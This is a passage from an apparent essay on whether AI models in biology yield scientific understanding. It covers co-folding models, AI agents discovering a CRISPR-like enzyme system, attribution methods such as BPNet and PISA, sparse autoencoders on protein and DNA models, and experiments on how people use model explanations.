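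Hasyim also found signs that Boltz-2 had learned some physics. The parts of Src that varied most in Boltz-2's structures were largely those that move when the enzyme becomes active, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 is a perfect match). In another protein, p38α, Boltz-2 nearly always put a certain ligand in the main pocket. When Hasyim added a second ligand that also binds there, Boltz-2 moved the first to another pocket, as in a known crystal structure. But that structure was in the training data, so the model may have memorised it. Hasyim concludes that Boltz-2 learned some physics and also memorised some of its training data.

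These results are a problem for the prediction-first view by its own standard, because they are failures of prediction. A biologist who wants to know how a mutation affects a drug's binding needs predictions about an altered protein, and the models often get these wrong. Supporters can answer that better training data will fix this, and it might, though Hasyim notes that developers have already begun training on data about how proteins move.

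They can also point out that a model may be useful without much physics. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* cites studies in which researchers searched for new ligands using either AlphaFold2's structures or experimental ones, and found similar numbers of ligands, of similar quality, with both. So researchers can do without physical understanding for some tasks, but they need evidence about which tasks those are.

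### Whether the one who understands must be human

So far the choice has been between human understanding and no understanding. A third possibility is that an AI system understands. Krenn and colleagues collected accounts from dozens of scientists and describe three roles that AI and other advanced computer systems can play:

- **A computational microscope** shows people something that they can't observe directly. For example, simulations of the coronavirus spike protein revealed new functions of the sugars attached to it.
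- **A source of inspiration** draws attention to something surprising. A computer search for the structure of ammonia under high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ where researchers expected densely packed NH₃. They recognised this as a kind of ionisation familiar from acid-base chemistry, and can now apply the idea without a computer.
- **An agent of understanding** grasps a new idea itself and applies it elsewhere. In 2022, Krenn and colleagues knew of no examples.

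They offer two sufficient conditions for an AI to have gained scientific understanding. The AI can meet de Regt's criterion for a theory and use the theory's consequences in a new context, or it can pass its understanding on to a human expert. AlphaFold2 does neither, because it produces structures but no explanations.

Their test for passing on understanding involves a teacher, a student and a referee. The teacher, who may be a human or an AI, explains a theory and its consequences to a human student. The referee then questions the teacher and the student separately, in various contexts. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations, the teacher has scientific understanding.

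The idea resembles Scriven's remark that examinations test understanding, and an advantage is that nobody has to look inside the machine. But an AI might pass by repeating a good textbook, so the test shows something new only if the theory is new. Krenn and colleagues also set aside whether the explanation is true. A fluent teacher could teach a student a false theory that both explain well, and experiments would be needed to reveal the mistake.

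The test doesn't make human understanding optional either, because it uses a human's understanding as evidence of the machine's. Krenn and colleagues believe that an AI that truly understands something can always explain it to people, even if it is far beyond what experts now know. This is too optimistic if some phenomena have no description short enough for a person to understand, because an AI might then use a correct theory successfully without being able to teach it.

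### An enzyme system with no known function

In September 2026, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery by AI agents at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The agents were searching for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. Scientists gave the agents one research brief and a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. The agents then worked without human input for 21.5 hours, across 949 sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, and another reviewed it. The agents examined 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to the scientists.

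One report described a system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system has a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. It is laid out like CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing, but lacks the genes that usually accompany CRISPR. According to Constantin, an agent spotted the repeats "by eye" while reading the raw DNA. Before reporting them, it counted them and checked whether any known system or published paper had something similar.

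In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why this is difficult to automate with standard programs. Those programs sort sequences by features that people chose beforehand, so they miss other kinds of oddities. A human expert would notice them but can't read billions of sequences. Yoon and colleagues also traced the agent's observation to particular signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

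When Anthropic announced the system, nobody knew what it did. The scientists had shown that the row of repeats produces a set of separate short RNAs, but not that the enzyme is active or acts on those RNAs. Anthropic still called the function unknown when it updated the announcement in October.

The agents acted as what Krenn and colleagues call a source of inspiration. They did work that used to require an expert, and the model's opacity did no harm because anyone can look at the DNA and see the repeats. But the discovery is an observation, and biologists don't yet understand what the system does. To find out, they will probably need experiments that alter it, such as disabling the enzyme and seeing how the virus changes. An AI could plan these experiments and interpret the results.

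That is harder in biology than in mathematics. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) notes that a computer can often check a mathematical result almost at once, whereas a biological experiment is slow, costly and only partly informative. Laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but the paper describes the evidence for the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as still often anecdotal.

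### The case for theory

In *Philosophy of Biology* (eLife, 2026), Fine, Groh and colleagues argue that theory can help with the main challenges of cell and molecular biology, particularly those posed by very large sets of measurements. They agree that deep learning shows great promise for predicting such measurements, but think its successes tempt biologists to overvalue catalogues and accurate predictions.

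The discovery of Neptune, which Zakharova uses for another purpose, shows how a theory can help scientists recognise a strange observation and suggest what might explain it. Astronomers used Newton's theory to calculate how Uranus should move under the pull of the Sun and the known planets. Its actual motion was different, so they inferred that another planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune near the predicted position. A flexible model trained on the past positions of Uranus might have fitted the irregularities and made good forecasts, and nobody would have had a reason to look for another planet.

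Theory also helps with cases outside the data. A chemist who knows that opposite charges attract can predict that removing the positive charges around ATP will weaken its binding. AlphaFold3 had far more examples to learn from but often got such cases wrong.

Supporters of prediction can reply that theory may come later. In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off:

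wavelength = 364.5 nanometres × n² / (n² − 4), for n = 3, 4, 5 and so on

With n = 3, Balmer's formula gives 656 nanometres, the wavelength of the red line in hydrogen's spectrum. Balmer did not know why the formula worked. Niels Bohr explained it in 1913 with a theory of the atom, which he might have found much harder to develop without the formula. If physicists had ignored the formula until someone could explain it, they would have lost a valuable clue.

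Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion and perspectives on artificial intelligence biology*, defend a similar division of labour. They accept that structure prediction may not contribute directly to understanding how proteins fold, but deny that this makes it less valuable to science. They think predictive and mechanistic models may advance separately, and that biologists shouldn't hold back one because they lack the other. Lawrence and colleagues hope the two kinds of model will eventually converge, and that new ways of describing learned models may one day help people understand both AlphaFold2 and protein folding.

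This is a good reason not to demand understanding in advance, but it doesn't show that understanding will follow. Balmer's formula fits on one line, so Bohr could see what a theory had to explain. Theorists have no such target in AlphaFold2's parameters. Zakharova notes that scientists have not found a principle of folding from the hundreds of millions of structures AlphaFold2 has predicted. To get from prediction to theory, someone will probably have to find a much shorter description inside the trained model, or write a new one that makes the same predictions.

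## The view that biology can be read out of an accurate model after training

Many genomics researchers already look for shorter descriptions inside trained models. They make a model as accurate as they can, whether or not anyone can understand it, then experiment on it to find which patterns its predictions depend on. They treat those patterns as hypotheses about the cell. Wong and colleagues similarly searched molecules for the substructures behind their networks' antibiotic scores.

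Experiments are much easier to run on a model than in living cells. A stretch of 1,000 DNA letters has 3,000 possible single-letter changes and about 4.5 million possible pairs of changes. Nobody could make all of these in cells, but a computer can predict the effect of every single-letter change and of any pair that looks interesting. The results are of little use if the model predicts badly, so the model must first be accurate. Even with an accurate model, Breiman's Rashomon effect is a concern, because another model might predict equally well from different patterns.

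### Mutating DNA in the computer

The simplest experiment is to change the input and record how the prediction changes. Suppose that a model predicts how strongly a transcription factor binds to a stretch of DNA, and a researcher wants to know whether two motifs, A and B, work together. The researcher starts with random DNA that contains neither motif, then inserts A, B or both. These numbers are invented:

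| Motif A | Motif B | Predicted binding |
|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 1 |
| present | absent | 2 |
| absent | present | 2 |
| present | present | 7 |

Each motif adds 1 on its own, so if their effects simply added up, the two together would give 3. The model predicts 7, which is 4 more:

interaction = 7 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 4

The final 1 is there because each 2 includes the background binding of 1, so subtracting both takes the background away once too often.

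The size of the interaction depends on whether the researcher expects independent effects to add or to multiply. Each motif alone doubles binding, so if the effects multiply, the two together would give 4, and the predicted 7 is 1.75 times that. If the model had predicted 4, a researcher who adds effects would report an interaction of 1, and one who multiplies them would report none.

Random DNA may contain a third motif by chance, so researchers average the predictions over many random sequences. They can also start from real DNA and replace one of its motifs with random letters. Real DNA is more like the training data, but it often has other motifs nearby that can make up for the missing one.

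### Attribution scores

Changing one thing at a time can mislead when motifs interact. With both motifs present, removing A or B alone lowers the prediction from 7 to 2. The two losses of 5 add up to 10, although the motifs together raise the prediction by only 6. If either motif alone were enough to give 7, removing just one would change nothing, so both would score 0.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging each motif's contribution over every possible order of adding the motifs. In the first case, A contributes 2 − 1 = 1 if it comes first and 7 − 2 = 5 if it comes second, an average of 3. B also gets 3, and the scores add up to 6, the combined effect of the two motifs. In the second case, each motif contributes 6 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so each again gets 3. The scores are the same in both cases, although the motifs cooperate in the first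 and can replace each other in the second. Researchers therefore still need experiments on pairs of motifs to find out how they interact.

A thousand letters have far too many possible orders to try. Programs such as DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP approximate the answer by working backwards through the network, from the prediction to the letters, and dividing the credit at each layer. They measure each letter's contribution against reference sequences, which may be shuffled versions of the same DNA.

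The scores for one stretch of DNA highlight a few letters in that stretch. To find patterns that recur across the genome, researchers use a program called TF-MoDISco, which works in three steps:

1. It collects the short stretches with high scores.
2. It lines them up with one another and groups the similar ones.
3. It averages the scores at each position within a group.

The result is a motif in which each letter is weighted by how much it affects the predictions. Older programs find motifs by looking for sequences that occur unusually often, whether or not those sequences have any effect.

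### BPNet and the spacing of motifs

*Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (Avsec, Weilert and colleagues, 2021) is an early and influential example of combining these methods. The team measured where four transcription factors, Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4, bind to DNA in mouse embryonic stem cells, then trained a deep network called BPNet to predict the binding, letter by letter, from 1,000 letters of sequence.

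On held-out chromosomes, BPNet located the binding sites about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. It was much worse at predicting the total amount of binding in a region, with a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.94 between repeats. The team suspected that the total depends on things outside the 1,000 letters.

TF-MoDISco found 51 patterns, 18 of them unusually long. Most of the long ones came from retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that have copied themselves around the genome. Because the copies are nearly identical, a program that counts letters would identify the whole repeat as a motif, but the averaged scores highlighted only the short parts that affected the predicted binding. The team chose 11 representative motifs and inserted pairs of the main ones into random DNA, varying the distance between the two.

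The predictions followed two rules. First, Nanog binds to its motif more strongly when another Nanog motif or a Sox2 motif is close by, and this effect rises and falls about every 10.5 letters as the distance between the motifs increases. The DNA helix makes a full turn in about the same distance, so motifs with this spacing lie on the same side of it. Nobody had put the shape of the helix into BPNet. Second, a nearby Sox2 motif increases Nanog binding, but a nearby Nanog motif does not increase Sox2 binding.

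Five models trained on different subsets of the data gave the same spacing pattern. This reduces the worry about the Rashomon effect, though all five had the same design. The 10.5-letter rhythm, which biologists had missed for years, also appears in the distances between motifs in the mouse genome and in the binding measurements themselves.

To test the rules in living cells, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues chose one place in the genome with both a Sox2 motif and a Nanog motif. They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change two letters of the Sox2 motif in some cells and two of the Nanog motif in others. The edits had the effects BPNet had predicted. Changing the Sox2 motif stopped Sox2 from binding there and reduced Nanog binding throughout the region. The Nanog change reduced Nanog binding at the motif and at the regularly spaced sites around it, but did not affect Sox2 binding.

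This build-it test is a good test of the rule about direction, because the result would have been different if each factor had helped the other. It is a weaker test of the spacing rule, since the team did not change the distance between the motifs. A more direct test would insert five letters between two motifs, putting them on opposite sides of the helix, and check whether Nanog binding falls.

The spacing rule also does not identify the mechanism that produces the spacing. Proteins on the same side of the helix may touch and hold each other in place. Alternatively, Nanog may bind more readily to the exposed side of DNA wrapped around a nucleosome, one of the protein spools that package DNA in the cell. Both mechanisms would produce the same spacing, so biologists need other experiments to distinguish them.

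Nobody can follow BPNet from input to output, but a biologist who knows that Sox2 helps Nanog can predict, without running the network, what deleting a Sox2 motif will do. That rule is therefore intelligible in de Regt's sense even though BPNet is not. Ratti and López-Rubio could fairly say that the explanation now comes from the rule. Researchers who use this strategy have little reason to object, since they were looking for the rule.

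### PISA and the problem of experimental bias

Ordinary attribution gives each DNA letter a single score for its effect on the whole predicted region. If a motif raises the signal by 3 in one place and lowers it by 3 in another, its score is 0 and researchers may overlook it. *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps such effects from canceling out. The work comes from the laboratory of Julia Zeitlinger, who also helped lead the BPNet project.

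Their method, PISA, calculates a separate Shapley value, P(i→j), for the effect of each input letter i on the predicted signal at each position j. Researchers can plot the values as a grid, with the DNA sequence along one side and the predicted signal along the other. A letter's effect on its own position lies on the diagonal, and a motif that acts at a distance appears as a long stripe.

In a model of fruit-fly embryos, PISA showed that a repeated CA sequence lowers the accessibility of the DNA in the middle and raises it slightly on both sides. When the team simulated mutations in 712 of these repeats, the dip disappeared but the total signal hardly changed, so a single score could miss the motif.

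The grid also shows how far a motif's influence extends. In the mouse stem cells, the combined motif for Oct4 and Sox2 affects binding over about 150 letters, while the Nanog motif acts only very close by. This fits earlier evidence that Oct4 and Sox2, but not Nanog, can open tightly packed DNA. *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* provides further support, because its model, trained on DNA accessibility, recovered the expected motifs for Oct4, Sox2, Klf4 and Zic3 but not the one for Nanog.

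Laboratory methods leave patterns in the data, and a model can predict those patterns too. To map nucleosomes, biologists often use an enzyme called MNase, which digests loose DNA and leaves the DNA wrapped in nucleosomes intact. But MNase also cuts more readily at A and T. A model trained on the results predicts this cutting bias along with the nucleosomes, and both raise its measured accuracy because the held-out data come from experiments with the same enzyme. A researcher could then mistake the enzyme's bias for a property of the cell.

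McAnany and colleagues found a clever way to separate the two. Their model predicts both ends of each nucleosome, which are about 150 letters apart. A letter that shifts the nucleosome should affect both ends equally. A letter that only makes MNase more likely to cut should affect only the nearby end. Let N be a letter's effect on the nucleosome and B its effect on the enzyme. Near one end, the calculation is:

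(N + B) − N = B

The team trained a second model on these differences to predict only the bias, then used it to remove the bias from the nucleosome model. Before the correction, TF-MoDISco returned so many patterns caused by MNase that it was hard to pick out the biological ones. Afterwards, most of the motifs were already known to affect nucleosomes. The correction works because MNase's preferences are local. A bias that acted over longer distances would be harder to distinguish from biology.

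The model also located 12,791 runs of A that help to position nucleosomes in yeast. Each has only a weak influence, but their combined influence is considerable. Standard searches can't find them without also returning many false matches, because runs of A are common and most don't help to position nucleosomes.

The team then used the model to redesign a piece of yeast DNA. Near the gene *PHO5*, a nucleosome covers a site where the transcription factor Pho4 binds strongly. The team used a search program to find changes to up to three DNA letters that would uncover this site without altering it. Two of the chosen changes created a motif for another factor, Abf1, which the model predicted would push the nucleosome aside. The team made the changes with CRISPR, and the nucleosome moved as predicted. One of two further designs also worked, but in the other the model wrongly predicted a stable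 nucleosome.

Two successes out of three is a small sample, but the model had not been trained on these arrangements of DNA, so the test was more demanding than predicting another stretch of natural yeast DNA. McAnany and colleagues caution that PISA can reveal a rule that connects sequence to signal, but not which proteins are responsible. For example, a motif for the fly protein Zelda predicts chemical marks on the nucleosomes around it. Zelda may recruit the enzyme that adds the marks, or it may only open the DNA so that other proteins can. The team also has no mathematical method for turning PISA's grids into general rules, so people still have to work out the rules by looking at the plots.

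### Motif lists from newer models

Researchers now use these methods to compile lists of motifs for whole cell types. *ChromBPNet* describes a model of DNA accessibility that separates enzyme bias from the biological signal. The researchers applied DNA attribution and TF-MoDISco to five human cell lines and found between 41 and 60 distinct motifs in each. Each list is short enough for a biologist to read, and many of the motifs belong to transcription factors already known to be important in those cells.

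Some of these readings have become reference data in JASPAR, a database that biologists use to look up the motifs of transcription factors. *JASPAR 2026* reports that, for the latest version, the curators trained a separate BPNet model on each of a large set of human binding experiments and extracted the motifs that contributed most to the predictions. They kept only those supported by test-tube experiments, which left motifs for 240 factors. That check matters because a factor often binds with the help of others, so a model of its binding in cells will also pick up its partners' motifs.

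This strategy assumes that a more accurate model contains more biology to find. *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution* provides some evidence for this by comparing an older model of immune cells with a version that makes finer-grained predictions. In 1,082 sequences on which the newer model did better, it picked up 23 groups of motifs significantly more often than the older one. But because the sequences were chosen from those on which the newer model was ahead, the comparison doesn't show that every gain in accuracy brings new motifs.

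### Sparse autoencoders

Mutation and attribution connect a model's input to its output, and a sparse autoencoder can be used to study the activity in between. The numbers in an embedding are hard to read because each usually responds to several unrelated things. MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* gives the example of a protein that a model represents with 480 neurons. A sparse autoencoder spreads this information over perhaps 20,000 nodes, or features, so that each can respond to fewer things.

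Let x be the list of numbers inside the model at one position in a protein. The autoencoder rebuilds it as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant list, each d is a list of numbers that defines a feature, and each f is how active that feature is. Training looks for values that minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

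Suppose x is (3, 4) and b is zero. The autoencoder could rebuild x from two features, (1, 0) with activity 3 and (0, 1) with activity 4, or from a single feature, (0.6, 0.8), with activity 5. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the single feature. If the model produces (3, 4) wherever a protein binds zinc, the autoencoder then has one feature for zinc binding in place of two numbers that are each also used to represent many other things. Some autoencoders drop the penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the most active features.

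Nothing in this objective refers to biology. After training, researchers have to work out what each feature means, usually by looking at the proteins in which it is most active and comparing them with a database.

### What autoencoders have found in protein models

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of the protein model ESM-2, expanding the 320 neurons in each layer to 10,420 features. They compared the features with 433 labels from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins that experts have annotated. They counted a feature as matching a label if its F1 score was above 0.5. F1 combines precision, the share of a feature's active positions that have the label, with recall, the share of labelled cases that the feature detects.

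Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a label, compared with at most 46 neurons. The proportions were closer, at about 24 per cent of features and 14 per cent of neurons, but the features covered 143 biological concepts and the neurons only 15. When Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and repeated the analysis, no feature matched a biological concept, though hundreds matched single types of amino acid. The concepts therefore came from what ESM-2 had learned, not from the autoencoder.

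Simon and Zou matched features to labels generously, counting a region as detected if the feature was active anywhere in it. One feature was active at just two positions in a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall was 0.011 when counted position by position and 1 under this rule. The rule is reasonable for a feature that picks out a small but reliable part of a region, but a match doesn't show that the feature covers everything the label does.

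Across the layers, Swiss-Prot labels fitted fewer than 20 per cent of the features. The rest may represent biology that the database lacks, patterns that help to predict amino acids but have no function, or nothing coherent. Simon and Zou gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins with different levels of activity for each feature and had it write a description of the feature. They tested each description by using it to predict how active its feature would be in various proteins. A good prediction shows that the description fits the feature, but the feature may still have no biological function.

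*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares features with laboratory measurements. The researchers chose features that matched known functions, such as binding the energy-carrying molecule ATP, and checked how mutations changed the features' activity. The more positions at which a mutation lowered a feature's activity, the more function the protein had lost in laboratory tests. The autoencoder was not trained on those tests, so the result is independent evidence that the features are related to protein function.

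Autoencoders are now available for much larger models. In January 2026, the company EvolutionaryScale and the research organisation Biohub released one for ESMC-6B, a protein model with 6 billion parameters. The autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which exactly 64 are active at each amino acid, and the language model GPT-5 wrote a description of every feature. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* says only that a feature "may represent" a biological property, such as a zinc-binding site.

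Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, used these features to sort microbial enzymes into 161 types. A simple linear classifier that used the 64 strongest features of each protein was right 78.9 per cent of the time, compared with 80.5 per cent for BLASTp, the standard program for finding similar proteins. Adding the strength of each feature raised the classifier's accuracy to 85.6 per cent. BLASTp found no similar protein for 123 of the 974 test enzymes. For those, the classifier without feature strengths had the right type among its top five predictions 62 per cent of the time.

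Hu and colleagues think that the descriptions also show why an enzyme belongs to its class. The most informative feature for hydrolases, which use water to break chemical bonds, has a description that fits the best-known catalytic site in these enzymes. That is encouraging, but the feature's mutual information with enzyme class is only 0.025. A feature active in every hydrolase and no other enzyme would score above 0.5. The classifier therefore gets its accuracy from many features, and understanding the top one reveals little about how the classifier reached its answer.

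Several studies propose new biology that still needs to be tested in experiments. Simon and Zou used features to suggest annotations missing from Swiss-Prot. Hu and colleagues also searched an atlas of proteins and listed 169,859 groups that look like enzymes of unknown function, though they selected these by known protein domains, not by the autoencoder's features. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports features that recovered some amino acids known to keep nanobodies (small antibody fragments) stable in heat, and pointed to others that nobody has characterised. The evidence is stronger for the regulatory DNA models, because biologists have used them to choose DNA edits and observed the results.

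### Evo 2

Evo 2 is a foundation model trained on about 128,000 genomes from across the tree of life. Its developers, working with the interpretability company Goodfire, trained a sparse autoencoder that turns 4,096 numbers from one of Evo 2's layers into 32,768 features. One feature was active on prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome, even though nobody had given Evo 2 labels for prophages.

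An independent benchmark, *LAMBDA*, tested this feature on other bacterial genomes. In some it picked out the prophages cleanly, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained to find prophages from Evo 2's embeddings scored 0.680. It is impressive that a single unlabelled feature comes so close, but its name fits better in some genomes than in others.

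The features have been less useful so far for gene regulation. In October 2026, CAIRN Institute's *Can a DNA Language Model Tell You Where a Gene Starts?* reported tests on 1,500 pieces of DNA from three plants and two mammals. The features scored 0.889 at telling the start of a gene from the gene itself in the plant *Arabidopsis*, but 0.545 in humans and 0.500 in mice (guessing gives 0.5). They were much better at identifying which branch of life a sequence came from. These are small tests from a small institute. They also concern the autoencoder's features, so Evo 2 may contain information about regulation that the features miss. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* similarly reports that features from single-cell models match known biology but contain little about which genes control which.

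With 32,768 features, some will fit almost any label by chance. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) describes a search for features linked to DNA of biosecurity interest. The researchers selected and displayed the features using the same data, so they call their results descriptive associations, not validated features. As with any learned model, the remedy is to choose the feature on one set of genomes and test it on another.

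### Oh's defence

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) offers a philosophical justification for this strategy. Oh thinks scientists should consider three things together: the phenomenon, the function the model has learned, and the simpler account people draw from it. Critics usually ask whether an interpretation matches the model, but an account that leaves out some of what the model does may still help scientists understand the phenomenon.

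Oh's defence has two principles. *Mediated understanding* means that scientists learn about the phenomenon by going back and forth between the model, the interpretation method, existing knowledge and experiments. They draw a hypothesis from an interpretation, test it by experiment, and use the result to choose better methods. *Bounded factivity* means that an interpretation can be approximate as long as scientists state its limits and check that it holds within them. Scientists already accept this for idealised models, such as the model of a gas whose molecules take up no space.

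The work on MNase is a good example of both. McAnany and colleagues knew enough about the enzyme to recognise its pattern in the PISA plots. They corrected the model, used it to map known motifs across the yeast genome and tested its designs in living cells. Their account of nucleosomes leaves out most of what the network computes, and they state its limits.

Oh also compares models with human experts. Experts often make good decisions but construct their explanations afterwards, and studies have found that what experts attend to can differ from the reasoning they report. People still trust experts because of their record. Oh argues that scientists can trust post-hoc interpretations on similar grounds.

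The comparison gives more support for trusting an expert's decisions than for trusting the explanations. If a doctor's diagnoses are usually right but the reasons given for them are often invented, a medical student should rely on the diagnoses and be wary of the reasons. Likewise, a network's accuracy is evidence only for its predictions. Interpretations of the network need separate testing, and Oh reports a study that found many popular interpretation methods no better than assigning scores at random. Oh therefore excludes such methods from the defence and relies on methods designed for a particular task and tested by experiment.

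That answer relies mostly on the experiment. Duede would say that the interpretation then belongs to discovery and the experiment to justification. Oh goes further and claims that repeated success can justify some trust in a method before the next experiment. This seems right, but it requires a record of many tests of the same method, including the ones that fail. PISA's nucleosome designs have a short record of this kind, but nobody has started one for most autoencoder features.

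Oh also limits the defence to supervised models, which train on labelled examples, and excludes generative models. BPNet is supervised, with laboratory measurements of binding as its labels. Evo 2 is generative and learns from DNA alone, so there is no measured quantity to check its features against until someone chooses one.

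## How intelligibility is tested, and whether readable results are true

Researchers often decide for themselves that a motif list or a feature description is readable. De Regt's criterion allows a better check because it concerns what people can do with a model, which an examiner can test.

For the model of a gene with an activator and a repressor, an examiner could ask biologists what expression the model predicts when a is 3 and r is 1 (the answer is 37.5). Asking whether the prediction rises or falls when the repressor doubles is closer to de Regt's criterion, because the answer requires no calculation. The examiner could also ask when the model is likely to be badly wrong, or which experiment would be most useful next. These last two questions are harder because the formula alone doesn't contain the answers. A biologist also has to know something about cells, for example that a third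 protein might affect the gene.

Some questions about direction have no single answer. If a rises from 1 to 9, expression goes up from 25 to 36 when r rises from 1 to 1.5, but down to 22.5 when r rises from 1 to 3. Someone who knows only that both proteins increase should answer that expression could go either way, and that answer has to count as correct in a fair test.

Gusicuma and Freitas (2026) handle this problem in *MechReasoner* with a simulator that works out every behaviour a qualitative description allows. They used it to write 1,120 questions about 18 physical mechanisms, such as electrical circuits, and put the questions to language models. The best model they tried, GPT-5.5, which newer models have since replaced, answered 76.1 per cent of the simplest group of questions correctly and 38.0 per cent of the most complex group. They didn't test people, but the same method could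 produce questions with reliable answers for that purpose.

### Three levels of evaluation

Judgements of interpretability used to rest largely on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it", according to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They propose three levels of evaluation:

- In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task, such as diagnosing patients with the model's help. This gives the most direct evidence but takes a lot of the experts' time.
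- In human-grounded evaluation, people who need not be experts do a simplified task.
- In functionally grounded evaluation, nobody does a task. Researchers measure a stand-in for readability, such as how few variables a model uses.

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest several simplified tasks. In *forward simulation*, people see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they also see the output and say what change to the input would produce a different one. Researchers can also ask people which of two explanations is better, but the answer may reflect only a feeling of understanding.

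Functional measures require the fewest resources, and Doshi-Velez and Kim think they are most appropriate for kinds of model that people have already shown they can use. Biologists often rely on them without first showing that people can use the model. Counting the autoencoder features that match a database label, for example, doesn't show that a biologist can predict anything from the features. Functional tests can still expose problems. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, compared methods for interpreting models that predict where transcription factors bind, and found that the methods often gave contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

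### Pricing apartments with a model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four online experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Each person was given a model with either two variables (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The models gave the same predictions for almost every apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour came from what they could see of the model.

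In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on 10 apartments and then estimated the prices of 12 new ones. For each new apartment, those given a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who could see the weights of the two-variable model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow it any more closely than people followed the eight-variable black box, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

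The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price estimate was much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same results.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who could see its weights were no longer worse at spotting its mistakes. The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. They tested this on another 800 people by showing some of them a message that pointed out the unusual numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who could see the weights again corrected the model less, but with it there was no significant difference.

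People can therefore do well at forward simulation and badly at spotting errors, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) adds to the doubts about simplicity, because it found no evidence that the number of variables affects how well people can tell which of two models is more accurate.

The apartment experiments don't show that transparency is useless, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the strange apartment after seeing from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms. They had time to study the model and a reason to look for its weaknesses, as a biologist usually would. The participants were members of the public doing a short paid task. The model was also far simpler than models like BPNet.

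### Predicting without being able to explain

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which 200 people saw jagged lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short section contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the line was random, with peaks and valleys of similar size. Coloured highlighting marked the section that mattered, much as biologists use attribution scores to mark letters of DNA. After 20 practice lines with feedback, people predicted the class of 20 new lines.

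There was no real AI. The researchers made up the rule, so they could control exactly how accurate the highlighting was:

| Overlap between highlighting and the correct section | Average share of correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so people learned very little once the highlighting was 30 per cent off. The results don't establish whether 85 per cent overlap is worse than perfect overlap.

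Even perfect highlighting helped only some people. Of the 51 who had it, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly, while many of the others did little better than chance. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, 12 of those 23 named the right one, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of these last 11 may have known the pattern but been unable to put it into words. They would meet de Regt's criterion, which requires only that people recognise consequences, but not Ylikoski's requirement that scientists can also explain to others what they understand.

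People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Of those shown perfect highlighting, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37 per cent of those shown the worst highlighting, although that group's performance was close to chance. Self-ratings were related to performance only when the highlighting was perfect, and then only weakly to moderately.

### A benchmark for scientific understanding

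De Regt has since helped to propose a test of understanding itself. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, treat understanding as an ability and would test people and AI systems with the same three kinds of question. For the bacterial restriction system, the questions might be:

- What does the modification enzyme attach to the cell's DNA?
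- Why doesn't the restriction enzyme cut the cell's own DNA?
- What would happen if the modification enzyme stopped working?

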